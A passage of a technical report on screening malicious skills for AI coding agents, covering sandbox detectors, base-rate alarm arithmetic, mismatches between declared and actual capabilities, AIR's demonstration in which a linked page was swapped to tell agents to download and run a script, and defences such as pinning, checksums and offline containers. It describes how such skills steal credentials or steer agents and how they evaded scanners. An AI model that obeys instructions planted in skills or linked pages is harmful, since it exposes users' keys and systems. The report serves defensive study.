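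The collection is also uniform. According to *MalSkillBench*, 86.6% of the 703 skills show the same malicious behaviour and 81% come from two accounts. A detector that recognised only that behaviour would catch 86.6% of the collection, close to the 87.3% that SkillDetonate caught of its 622 skills. Nothing suggests that SkillDetonate is so limited, since it did well on the more varied artificial skills, but the 87.3% mostly measures how well it handles one campaign.

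MalSkillBench reports the same problem in its ranking of detectors. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when scored on the real skills alone.

### Why SkillDetonate missed some attacks

The team traced each missed attack among the 622 to one of three causes. In most cases, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out, so there was nothing to record.

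Other skills needed something the sandbox lacked, such as a working server, an API key or an account with some service. Old samples are especially likely to fail this way because their authors' servers may have gone offline. A newly published malicious skill probably still has a working server, so SkillDetonate could do better on new submissions than on this collection.

A few skills ran past the time limit of 900 seconds.

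SkillDetonate has only two verdicts, so it labels a skill "safe" both when the agent ignored the harmful instruction and when the agent tried everything and nothing bad happened. A third verdict for the first case, like the "inconclusive" that Zhao and colleagues use, would let the operator repeat those runs with another model or a different task.

The team suggests reducing the misses with simulated online services, repeated runs with differently worded requests, and a model trained to carry out every instruction in a skill, however suspicious. Such a model would be dangerous on a user's computer but useful in a disposable sandbox. A skill may also behave differently when it detects a test, and no sandbox can rule this out completely.

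### How many alarms would be real

Even a detector with 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the skills it flags. The result depends on how many of the skills it examines are malicious. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) set out this problem for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. His formula works for skills too:

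> share of flagged skills that are malicious = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of all skills that are malicious, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate.

If 0.16% of 100,000 skills were malicious, the share confirmed in the study of 98,380 skills, SkillDetonate would catch about 155 of the 160 malicious ones. It would also flag 2% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or about 1,997. Only 155 of the 2,152 flagged skills, or 7%, would be malicious.

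| Share of all skills that are malicious | Skills flagged per 100,000 | Share of flagged skills that are malicious | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2,152 | 7% | 5 |
| 1.9% | 3,805 | 48% | 57 |
| 5% | 6,750 | 72% | 150 |

The middle row uses a count by the security company Snyk, which *MalSkillBench* cites, of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. Even 5% is not far-fetched for a registry under attack. Gao and colleagues cite a count of at least 1,184 malicious skills that had appeared on ClawHub, and in March 2026 the registry listed 18,412 skills in all. (The two counts may come from different dates, and the registry had probably removed many of the 1,184.)

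When malicious skills are rare, lowering the false-positive rate increases the share of alarms that are genuine far more than improving recall does. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, halving the false-positive rate would raise that share from 7.2% to 13%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 7.4%. Data tracking is valuable because it reduces false positives, and without it fewer than 1% of alarms would be genuine.

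The calculation therefore relies most on the 2% figure, which has the least evidence behind it. Over its plausible range of 0.4% to 6%, the share of alarms that are genuine would vary from about 3% to 28%.

False-positive rates also vary greatly between collections of skills. Cisco's scanner flagged 2% of SkillJect's harmless skills in their original form. In tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, the standard version of the scanner flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills (55%), counting any skill with at least one alert as flagged. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which used different settings again, it flagged 1.1% of the harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones. No detector in that comparison had both high recall and few false alarms on skills from unfamiliar sources.

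In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured how unfamiliar sources affect their detector, a small language model trained to recognise malicious SKILL.md files. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless skills from the same sources as its training data and 36.0% of those from new sources. It also wrongly flagged all 90 harmless skills in one artificial set where the harmless and malicious versions differed only in their commands.

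SkillDetonate should be less prone to this failure because its rules rely on the operator's lists rather than on examples of malicious skills. But a marketplace contains many honest skills that send keys to services the operator has never heard of.

### Using SkillDetonate as a gate

A registry could run SkillDetonate on every submission and reject whatever it flags. If 0.16% of submitted skills are malicious, about 13 of every 14 rejected skills would be harmless. Their developers would complain, and the registry would soon be under pressure to loosen the rules or add more hosts to the allowlist.

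Marketplaces already have trouble with alarms from their scanners. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that the scanners flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then checked flagged skills against the code repositories they came from, to see whether the surrounding project explained the suspicious behaviour. Only 15 of 2,887 skill-repository pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A matching project doesn't prove that a skill is harmless, but the large drop suggests that most of the alarms were false.

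SkillDetonate makes more sense as a way to choose which skills a person should review. A registry with 500 submissions a day would have about 11 to review, roughly 10 of them harmless if the 2% false-positive rate holds. Each would come with a record of the rule it broke, and often the path from the secret to the host. The reviewer could then dismiss many quickly by checking whether the host belongs to the service named in the skill's description. At 153 seconds per skill, the tests would take about 21 hours of container time a day, so one container would be just enough.

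The reviewer would need to stay attentive through long runs of false alarms. Axelsson expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even when they had time to investigate each one.

A company has an easier task because it considers far fewer skills. If it tests 50 harmless skills, it can expect one false alarm, and its staff can investigate it properly. It can also write an allowlist for each skill, which a registry could hardly do for thousands of submissions.

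If 0.16% of submissions (1 in 625) are malicious, a skill that receives a "safe" verdict has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being malicious at 97% recall, or about 1 in 2,700 at the 77% recall calculated for real skills. On a registry where 5% of skills are malicious, about 1 in every 83 skills that pass would be malicious at 77% recall.

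## What 6,309 marketplace skills declare and what they do

SkillDetonate and similar detectors are built to tell malicious skills from harmless ones. In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues published a broader study of what ordinary marketplace skills can do after installation and how much of this their authors declare. They read 6,309 skills, ran all but three, and compared the results with the declarations.

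### How the study worked

The skills came from two marketplaces, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. The team chose them by popularity, leaving out the best-known skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody installs. The figures therefore describe this sample, not the marketplaces as a whole. Liu and colleagues ran only suspicious skills, whereas this sample was not limited to them.

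Separate models did the reading, running and judging:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 read every file in the folder and listed what the skill could do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this for 518 of the skills.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the agent that ran each skill in an isolated sandbox, which recorded processes, tool calls and network traffic.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the recordings for 5,769 skills. A Claude model judged five more, and the other 535 skills have no judge on record.

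A judge from another company, working from different evidence, is less likely to repeat the reader's mistakes.

Programs in the sandboxes could not connect freely to the internet ("no open egress"). In three runs, the agent, with a skill loaded, tried to send data out in a way the team classed as theft. As in the first `csv-summary` run, the restriction may have hidden some behaviour.

The team scored threat and risk separately. Threat means evidence of malicious intent, and risk means how much damage a skill's capabilities could do, whatever its author intended. The scanner classified 338 skills (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious and found risk in 3,089 (49%). Of the 1,621 skills at the two highest risk levels, 1,306 had a benign verdict, so a review for malice alone would have passed about four in five of them.

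### A permission field that restricts nothing

The header of SKILL.md has one field that resembles a list of permissions, `allowed-tools`. The agent can use the listed tools without asking until the user sends the next message, according to *Extend Claude with skills* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation. The field does not block other tools, so a skill that lists only a file-reading tool can still tell the agent to run shell commands, though the agent may ask for approval first.

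The field therefore lets the author of a skill, possibly a stranger, decide which questions the user will not be asked. (An organisation can configure Claude Code to ignore these grants.)

Claude Code has another field, `disallowed-tools`, that does remove tools while a skill is active. It is not part of the shared standard, and claude.ai returns an error if an uploaded skill contains it. Claude Code silently ignores field names it does not recognise, so misspelling this one would leave the tools available.

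A skill's author cannot use `allowed-tools` to declare that the skill reads a password, an access key or an environment variable. The author could mention a key in `compatibility`, a free-text field for requirements, but Anthropic states that Claude Code does not act on that field.

### How accurate the declarations are

Of the 6,061 skills whose headers the team could read, only 770 (12.7%) used `allowed-tools`. For these, the team compared the tools listed there with what the contents of the folder made possible. The comparison covered five kinds of capability that the field can express, including shell commands, network access and reading files.

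| Tools listed, compared with what the skill can do | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | 300 | 39% |
| Too many | 147 | 19% |
| Too few of one kind and too many of another | 157 | 20% |
| A match | 166 | 22% |

In total, 457 lists (59%) left out something the skill could do. The omissions were mostly shell commands and network access, whereas skill authors tended to list file reading when the skill did not need it.

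Under the standard, authors list only the tools that the agent may use without asking, not everything the skill can do, so the 59% does not measure dishonesty. Leaving the shell off the list is the careful choice, because the user can still refuse each command. Listing tools that the skill does not need does more harm, because it removes the prompts for them, and 304 of the 770 skills did this. But a reviewer who reads the field as a complete list of capabilities will underestimate what most of the skills that use it can do.

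The field appeared almost twice as often in ClawHub skills as in skillsmp skills (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of the ClawHub lists left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Skillsmp publishers contributed an average of 4.1 skills each to the sample, so a few publishers' habits could account for part of the difference.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field that would restrict each skill through a list of permissions marked "allow", "confirm" or "deny". The software running the agent would check every tool call against the list and refuse anything missing from it. The permission vocabulary covers credentials, and it had a term for 99.93% of the protected items, such as files and web pages, that the team found in 1,260 real skills.

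In tests with malicious instructions inserted into skills, this system reduced the success rate of obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%, and of attacks that blended in with the skill's subject from 35.3% to 20.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute some of the attacks that still succeeded to overly broad permissions, and suggest limiting the riskiest permissions to named items. A network permission, for example, does not limit which hosts the skill may contact.

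### What to compare behaviour with

Seven in eight skills in the sample list no tools. Whether their behaviour "matches the declared purpose" depends on what a reader infers from the description.

Pandey and colleagues describe a hypothetical skill whose script reads a report, takes an access token from an environment variable and sends the report to an outside service. Suppose the skill's description is "Uploads a finished report to the team's reporting service."

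| What the skill does | Can `allowed-tools` express it? | Does the description suggest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a script from the shell | Yes | Not directly, but it is an ordinary way to do the job |
| Reads the report | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a token from an environment variable | No | Only if the reader knows that such services need a login |
| Sends the report to an outside host | Yes, as network access | Yes, but it does not name the host |

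A reviewer can write an expected-behaviour list by noting what each step in the description requires. Uploading a report to a private service normally requires a login, so the list would include one token for that service. The upload doesn't require a search of the user's home folder, because the report's location is already known.

The reviewer should take the permitted host from the service's own documentation, not from the skill. Otherwise a malicious author could name any server as the reporting service, and the comparison would show no mismatch.

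Two careful reviewers could still produce different lists from the same sentence, for example if only one expected the skill to save a copy of the report. It therefore makes sense to keep the list with the review, so that others can see the assumptions behind the verdict.

### Unit 42's comparison of claims, code and instructions

Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has automated this comparison. Its *Trust No Skill* introduces the method, and *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the details.

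The method describes every skill in terms of the same 29 capabilities. These fall into seven groups, which are network access, files, starting programs, environment variables, encoding, credentials, and instructions that manipulate the agent. "Delete a file" and "transmit a credential" are two of the 29. A parser and a language model collect the capabilities that the skill's metadata declares, and further programs and a model collect those found in its code and instructions. The comparison then needs only two subtractions:

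> undeclared = found − declared
>
> unused = declared − found

The language model must support each claimed capability with a quotation from the skill. A program removed the 5.7% of claims whose quotations did not appear in the skill's text.

The method found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw agent's registry, or 91.0% by a different way of counting. Slightly more than half of the 250,706 mismatches were undeclared capabilities, and the rest were declared capabilities that the skill did not use. Because mismatches are so common, a reviewer learns little from finding one.

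Wu and colleagues classified 163,754 of the mismatches by probable intent. They attribute 81.1% to oversight, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to malice. Two people checked whether the skill had the relevant capability in a sample of 150 mismatches. Where both reached a definite answer, they upheld between 88% and 98% of the claims about capability. But nobody checked the intent labels, and the method for assigning them has a weakness.

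It records that a skill reads a secret and sends data over the network, but not where the data goes, so a skill that uses a key to log in to its own service looks the same as one that steals the key. One of the fixed rules labels credential access combined with outgoing traffic as credential theft. The harmless `research-lookup` could easily trigger that rule. The 18.9% is therefore probably too high.

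The comparison is more useful as evidence for another judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 read 44 real malicious skills without help, it caught 14. When it also received the list of mismatches, and a fixed rule could overrule it on serious ones, the total rose to 28, but precision on that group of skills fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

The whole method is a static scan, with the usual blind spots. Unit 42's employer also sells security products for AI agents.

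### Four levels of verification

This kind of comparison shows what a skill declares, but not how much to rely on the declaration. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes giving every skill one of four labels. The label would determine when the agent must ask a person before taking an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

| Level | Requirement | When a person must approve irreversible actions |
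|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Always |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and signed a statement that it stays within its listed capabilities | When the action is not on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | When the action is not on the list |
| Formal | There is a proof, which a program can check, that the skill stays within its list | When the action is not on the list |

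The aim is to show fewer prompts, because people who see too many start approving them without reading. The skill keeps its level for the whole session, and any change to its files requires a new review.

Most of the 770 skills with an `allowed-tools` list would still count as unverified under this scheme, because their authors wrote the lists themselves and "declared" status requires a signature from someone the operator trusts.

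To reach the "tested" level, a skill must pass a run in which several agents, told to delete and alter things, work on a set of sample files. Every change to the files must then match an approved action in the log, and every approved action must match a change. Metere acknowledges that this test misses a skill that only reads data and secretly sends it elsewhere. The invented `csv-summary` could therefore pass, because stealing a key changes no files. The test also accepts a change to the right file with the wrong contents.

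The check made no mistakes in 27,000 simulated runs, but the faults in those runs were limited to the four kinds it is designed to find. The simulation does not measure how many malicious skills would pass.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes three checks by which a skill could reach the top level. In the first, a program works out every kind of effect the scripts could have, without running them, and confirms that all of them are on the list. The second makes the agent's software refuse any tool call outside the list. The third searches for short sequences of actions that would leave an unlogged change.

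In one example, a skill fetches a web page and summarises it. Analysis of the script shows that it also saves the page in a cache folder, which the skill's author had not declared. The author can either declare this or change the script.

A proof of this kind requires an analysis that never misses an effect. By default, the published software searches for known patterns, a method that can miss effects, so the top level currently implies more than the software can guarantee.

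### What reading found and what running found

Pandey and colleagues both read and ran almost every skill, so their results show how often the two methods agree. A skill appears in this table if either method found a threat or a risk.

| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Running only | 33 | 708 |
| Either method | 336 | 3,339 |

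Reading the skills flagged 303 as threats, and running them flagged 44. Both methods flagged 11 of the same skills, compared with about two expected if they had picked independently, which is a sign of real agreement. For risk, the overlap was 978, not much higher than the roughly 700 expected by chance, which suggests that the methods were mostly detecting different things.

The types of problem each method found support this. Reading found 776 skills that gave the agent more authority than its task required, and running found 182, because the extra authority is visible in the instructions even if the agent never uses it. Running found more skills with problems that spread beyond the component where they began (730 against 526), since these problems show up as actions.

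Some code will almost certainly not run during a test. The team found a group of skills with a set-up script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, although nothing in the instructions tells the agent to run it. The sandbox recorded nothing because the script never started.

Running the skills added little new evidence of threats. It turned up only three types of threat, and the team already knew that two of them produced false alarms, so some of the 33 skills flagged by running alone are probably harmless. Many of those flagged only by reading may not be covert attacks either. About a third of all the skills with any sign of a threat contained offensive security tools that were openly published as such, so they had no hidden behaviour for a sandbox to discover.

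The methods differed most on shell use. Based on their files, half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but only 518, or about one in twelve, did so in the recordings. One possible explanation is low coverage, since each skill normally ran once, on one task. The control runs suggest another.

### What the agent does without the skill

A recording also includes actions the agent would have taken without the skill. Separating those from the actions the skill caused requires a control run, like the baseline runs in *SkillSentry*.

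Most skills in the study had no control run. For a smaller group that did, the agent used the shell and read environment variables in every control run. Neither behaviour could therefore be evidence against a skill, even though both would look suspicious in the trace of a script that summarises a table.

For the other skills, the team assumed that anything common to most runs came from the agent. They discarded every process or tool name that appeared for at least half of the skills, and also excluded four of the agent's own programs by name. This is a rough substitute for a control. Something the agent does in 40% of runs passes the filter and looks like the skill's behaviour, while a program that most skills themselves use is removed from the results.

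The filter makes the one-in-twelve figure hard to interpret. If the agent opened a shell in most runs, the filter may have discarded the evidence. The recordings also show package managers and installers running for 1,105 skills, and agents usually start such programs from a shell.

It is suspicious that 518 is the number of skills with recorded shell use, the number with recorded reading of environment variables, and the number that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read. A single group of 518 skills may have gone through a different set-up, which recorded both behaviours every time. This is a guess, because Pandey and colleagues do not give the size of the group with control runs. If it is right, "one in twelve" is that group's share of the skills studied and does not measure how often skills use a shell.

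A control run without the skill helps only if the comparison is detailed enough. Both runs will show that the agent used the shell. But if the agent ran `scripts/upload.py` and read the variable `REPORT_TOKEN` only when it had the skill, those actions probably came from the skill.

One control run is rarely enough, because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose an agent searches the home folder in one run out of five, whatever skill it has. If a reviewer compares one run with the skill to one without it, the search will appear only in the run with the skill 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). Across 6,309 skills, the reviewer would wrongly blame about 1,000 skills for the search. If the reviewer instead requires the search to appear in all three runs with the skill and in none of three without it, the rate falls to 0.4%, or about 26 skills. The stricter rule will miss some behaviour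 that a skill causes only occasionally.

The same caution applies to the 54 skills that used an undeclared capability during a run. All of them had an `allowed-tools` list, and the recordings show the agent doing something outside it. Most have no control run to show whether the agent would have done it anyway.

### Repeatability and commercial interest

The team repeated 89 scans and got the same verdict in 84% of them. Most of the changes involved skills already close to the threshold for a suspicious or malicious verdict, but two skills went from benign to flagged. If 2% of the 5,971 benign skills changed this way, a second scan would flag about 120 skills in addition to the original 338. This estimate is based on only two cases, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

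The rules for changing a verdict also push up the number of flagged skills. Most increases in severity take effect automatically, while every decrease must wait for human review. This is sensible for a marketplace that wants to avoid missing an attack, but repeated scanning tends to add flagged skills faster than it removes them.

To look for missed threats, reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that had been classified as benign, and found no threats. The miss rate among skills classified as benign is therefore probably below 2.1%, which could still mean up to about 125 missed threats. There is no equivalent figure for false alarms because the review of flagged skills was unfinished when the study appeared.

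Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, the company that built and operates the scanner. The paper discloses this and states that no third party had evaluated the scanner. The company has an interest in showing that marketplaces need to measure what skills can do. Anyone can check how many skills use `allowed-tools` by reading the headers on the two marketplaces. The finding that 59% of the lists leave something out is harder to check, because it depends on the output of the scanner's model for each folder, and the company has not released the scanner's instructions or the full results.

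## A skill whose linked content changed after review

Pandey and colleagues scanned one version of each skill, usually once, so their results describe the skills as they were in July and August 2026. A skill can behave differently later even if nobody edits its folder, because it may rely on web pages and packages that other people control. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this with a skill of its own.

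### AIR's demonstration

The stated purpose of the skill, `brand-landingpage`, was to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), it contained no set-up instructions and instead sent the agent to documentation on an outside site that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation.

AIR submitted the skill to a public collection of 156 skills on GitHub, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR also tried scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the skills.sh registry, all of which rated the skill safe. AIR then advertised the skill to marketers, salespeople and designers.

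Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced the linked page. The new page had instructions for agents to download and run a script that only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR used these messages to count the agents and says it reached about 26,000, some on corporate accounts.

The skill's own files had not changed, so scanning them again would have turned up nothing new.

### What others confirmed

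Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the traces the experiment left on GitHub, including the submission, its review and the skill file. The file contained no malicious code and pointed to the outside site, as AIR had said. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its account.

The security firm Trail of Bits tested some of the same scanners three weeks before AIR's account appeared. The firm's *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes four skills that between them got past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh. These skills were malicious from the start, so the results support AIR's claim that a clean scan proves little, but don't show what happens when a page changes later.

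Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure of 26,000 or the corporate accounts. The messages went only to AIR, so outsiders can't check them for duplicates or test machines. AIR also had a commercial interest in a large number, because it was launching a managed skill marketplace, which it promoted at the end of its write-up.

AIR's later description, *Plugin4Shell*, published in September, states that the company "seized control of over 26,000 agents", but the script in the experiment only collected email addresses. The agents that ran it could also have run a more harmful script, but the damage would have depended on what each agent could access.

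### What a sandbox run would have recorded

None of the scanners AIR named runs the skill. If a reviewer had run `brand-landingpage` through an agent in a sandbox with a monitored internet connection before the page changed, the trace would have shown the agent reading genuine documentation and perhaps installing a design library. The same run a few weeks later would have shown the agent downloading and starting an unknown script, even though the first trace was accurate when it was recorded.

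A careful reviewer might still have rejected the skill before the change. Anthropic's checklist includes confirming that web addresses lead to the expected domains, and the documentation for a Google tool should be on a Google site. The trace would have shown the agent contacting a non-Google site.

That check works only if the address is already wrong at the time of review. A correct address can become dangerous later, for example if its owner lets the registration lapse. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case, found by the company Manifold Security, in which placeholder web domains cited by skills had begun sending visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw them. The researchers observed them on macOS, so a test in a Linux container might have received a harmless page.

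A sandbox run is therefore evidence about one version of a skill, with the outside content it received that day. To make clear what a run covered, the reviewer can keep these items with the trace:

- checksums of all files in the skill's folder
- the exact version of every package installed
- a copy of every page the agent or script fetched
- the names and versions of the agent and its language model
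- the date

### Version pinning and checksums

Pinning means telling the agent's platform to use a specific version of a skill. On the Claude API, a request that names no version gets the latest one. Anthropic warns that production agents will then run a new version as soon as anyone in the workspace uploads it. Anthropic recommends pinning in production, reviewing every update in full, and keeping the previous version in case the new one fails.

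Pinning protects against attackers who publish a harmless skill and add malicious code later, because an organisation that pinned an early version keeps the harmless one. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a campaign, based on research by Zenity Labs, in which attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that stole credentials.

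A pin works only if the software checks that it has installed the pinned version. In September, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not make this check for plugins, which are packages of agent extensions that can include skills. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code while the pin appeared intact. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reported on 21 September that Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 had fixed the flaw. Copilot had no fix yet, and Gemini CLI, which Google had discontinued, would not get one.

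Checksums give the organisation a check of its own. On Linux, this command records one for each file in the reviewed folder:

```
(cd skill && find . -type f -print0 | sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum) > reviewed.sha256
```

Before deployment, the operator runs the same command on the installed copy, saves the result as `installed.sha256`, and compares the two lists:

```
diff reviewed.sha256 installed.sha256
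```

No output means the files match. `sha256sum --check` tests only the files on the old list, so it would miss an added script.

AIR's skill would have passed this comparison both before and after the page changed. Pins and checksums fix the contents of the folder, but not what the skill fetches from elsewhere.

### Locked dependencies

Packages are the most common kind of outside content. If a script installs `pandas`, a Python package for working with tables, without naming a version, the installer normally fetches the newest suitable one, so the script may run different code next month. Specifying `pandas==2.2.3` fixes the version of pandas but not of the other packages it depends on.

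A lock file solves this by listing the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, usually with checksums. Python's package installer, pip, has a `--require-hashes` option that blocks any package whose checksum is missing from the list or doesn't match.

Few skill authors fix the version of every dependency. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of the 6,309 skills in their sample declared dependencies, and 2,830 of those (98.6%) had at least one with no fixed version. Seventy-five skills had a dependency on a host that an outsider might be able to take over. An outsider who did so could make the package malicious without the skill's author doing anything.

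An organisation can create the missing lock file during review, or install the packages once in a container image and use that image from then on. Neither method shows that a package is safe. If the author named a lookalike of a well-known package by mistake, every install from the lock file will include the lookalike. The lock file also keeps old security flaws in place until somebody updates it, and each update requires another review.

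### Copying remote content into the folder

A lock file doesn't cover web pages. The reviewer can save a copy of each page in the skill's `references/` folder and change the instructions so that the agent reads the copy. The copy then goes through review with the rest of the skill, and the checksums cover it.

This would have worked against AIR's demonstration, because the page was genuine when the skill was new. Agents would have kept reading the original version after AIR replaced the page. The reviewer would still have needed to lock any packages that the documentation told the agent to install.

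The copy will go out of date, which matters for a young product whose documentation changes often. The organisation also has to maintain its own edited version of the skill and add the author's later improvements by hand.

Some content can't be copied in advance, because a skill that looks up exchange rates or searches the web is useful only if it fetches new content. The skill's instructions can tell the agent to treat the result as data, not commands, but a language model may still follow a command in it. If it does, limits on the agent's network access and credentials have to contain the harm.

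### Read-only mounts

A skill may also change its own files. The scanner used by Pandey and colleagues labelled 180 skills in the sample as self-modifying, but the labels came from a language model, and Pandey and colleagues treat counts of rare labels as rough. There may be a good reason for a skill to change its files, such as saving notes for the next session, but after the first change the organisation is no longer using the version it reviewed.

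Mounting the skill's folder read-only, as in the review of `csv-summary`, prevents such changes in operation too. Skills that need to save something can have a separate folder, but the agent should not load instructions from it.

A read-only mount restricts only the processes inside the container. A program on the host can still change the original folder, and the change will appear in the container, so the operator should protect that folder too. The mount also doesn't protect files elsewhere, such as the agent's settings, if the script is allowed to write to them.

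### How much repeat runs help

An organisation can also run an approved skill again at regular intervals. How soon this reveals a changed page depends on the interval and on the chance, *c*, that a single run reaches the new content and records its effects. If the page changes at a random moment and the runs are independent, then:

> average delay before detection = interval × (1/*c* − 1/2)

The average delay is 3.5 days if runs are weekly and every run reaches the page. It rises to 31.5 days if only one run in five does. Daily runs would reduce these averages to half a day and 4.5 days.

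Even half a day can be too long, because an agent may follow the new instructions the first time it opens the page. Repeat runs are better for detecting problems than for preventing them.

Checking the linked pages directly takes fewer resources. A small program can fetch each page daily and compare it with the saved copy. This would detect a change even if the agent seldom opens the page, but it would also flag harmless edits, and a site could serve the program different content from what agents see.

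### When to run a skill again

Automatic scans may not run after such changes. Anthropic's Enterprise scan runs when members upload or edit a skill, so an edit to an outside web page wouldn't trigger it. The scan also leaves out skills the organisation had before it turned scanning on and skills uploaded through the API. The organisation therefore needs its own list of events that call for a new run.

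| What changed | How to notice | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | The checksums differ | The full review |
| A dependency | The lock file differs | A check of the package's changes, and every run that uses it |
| A linked page | The saved copy differs | A reading of the new page, and runs of the whole skill through an agent |
| The agent's language model | The operator changes it, or the provider announces a replacement | Runs of the whole skill through an agent |

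A new model doesn't change what a bundled script does with a given input, so earlier traces of the script run by itself remain useful. But the new model may pass the script different arguments, or follow an instruction that the old model didn't. Some services change which model a general name refers to without any action by the customer, so the operator should also pin the model's version where the provider allows it.

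Moving a skill to another agent product is a similar case, since the new product may grant different permissions or handle links differently. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a list of risks from a non-profit software security group, includes re-validation among the remedies for skills reused on another platform.

Anthropic also recommends repeating skill evaluations periodically, because models and ways of working change. These evaluations measure whether a skill still does its job well. With little extra work, an organisation could record traces during the same runs and compare them with earlier traces.

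### Harms outside a single run

Some harm appears only when an agent has several skills. For example, one skill can take another's name and be used in its place, a risk listed in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*. Anthropic advises testing a new skill alongside the existing ones to see whether it interferes with them, and the reviewer can record a trace of that test too.

A skill's advice can also steer an agent's later programming work towards a software package that an attacker controls. In May 2026, Liu, Hsu and colleagues tested whether existing tools could detect such skills in *Trust Me, Import This*. They made five skills, each for a different open language model, and checked them with eight tools.

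One of the tools was SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox from Permiso Security. It runs a skill and records the model's actions, network requests, file writes and attempts to read environment variables. It can also decrypt the skill's traffic inside the sandbox. Several detection programs and a language model (GPT-4.1 in this test) then examine the results.

SandyClaw flagged all five skills as malicious. Two of the three static scanners missed all five, and the third rated them low risk. Of the four tools based on language models or agents, one detected all five and the other three detected none.

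The result is encouraging but rests on little evidence. The same method produced all five skills, so a tool that detected one would probably detect the rest. The comparison included no harmless skills, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored just as well. GPT-4.1 may also have detected the steering from the skill's text, in which case running the skill added little.

The researchers then revised one skill using the reasons SandyClaw had given for flagging it. The verdict fell from malicious to suspicious, and the runtime result became benign. The revised skill was less effective but still steered the model to the chosen package in 65.5% of tasks. An organisation that blocks only skills judged malicious would have let it through, while one that sends suspicious skills to a human reviewer would have had another chance to catch it.

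## Network-free containers in live deployments

Repeat runs can reveal that an approved skill has changed, but perhaps only after agents have used the changed version. So an organisation also needs to limit what approved skills can do in daily use. One of the strictest limits is to run their scripts in a container with no network access, as Anthropic does for skills on the Claude API.

### The container on the Claude API

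Any API request that uses a skill must include Anthropic's code execution tool, because the skill runs in that tool's container. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the container has no internet access and allows no outbound requests. The tool has no setting that changes this.

Scripts have to rely on what the container already holds, which includes Python 3.11 and nearly 30 common libraries for tables, charts, and Word, Excel and PDF files. If a script needs another library, the author has to put its code in the skill's folder, and the reviewer must check that code too.

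The developer's application uploads the input files. The container gives each command a new, empty output folder, and the API returns any files the command leaves there. Everything else stays in the container, which has 5 GiB of storage.

Each request normally gets a new container, but a developer can reuse one for up to 30 days. Reuse suits long jobs, though anything a script leaves behind, such as a copy of a customer's file or an altered program, will still be there for the next request. Starting a new container for each customer avoids this.

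### The same skill in the Claude apps and in Claude Code

In the Claude apps, the network rules depend on the plan and its settings. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists four options for organisations:

- no network access
- package managers only, meaning sites that distribute software packages
- package managers and any domains the organisation adds
- all domains except those on a legal blocklist

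Individual plans allow package downloads by default, and Enterprise plans start with the network off. For Team plans, the same page lists both defaults in different places, so owners should check the setting.

On a user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, the operating system limits which files and hosts the agent's shell commands and any scripts they start can reach. Anthropic warns that the sandbox covers nothing else. The agent's file tools, web tools and MCP servers run outside it, so the sandbox's list of permitted hosts does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages.

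Two defaults weaken the sandbox further. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, sometimes without asking the user. If the sandbox can't start at all, Claude Code runs commands without one. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should turn off both behaviours with `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` and `failIfUnavailable: true`.

### OpenAI's hosted skills

OpenAI also runs skills in its own containers. OpenAI's *Shell* describes containers with no outbound access by default. Before a container can connect to a host, an administrator must add the host to the organisation's list of permitted hosts, and the developer must name it in the request. A request fails if it names a host outside the organisation's list.

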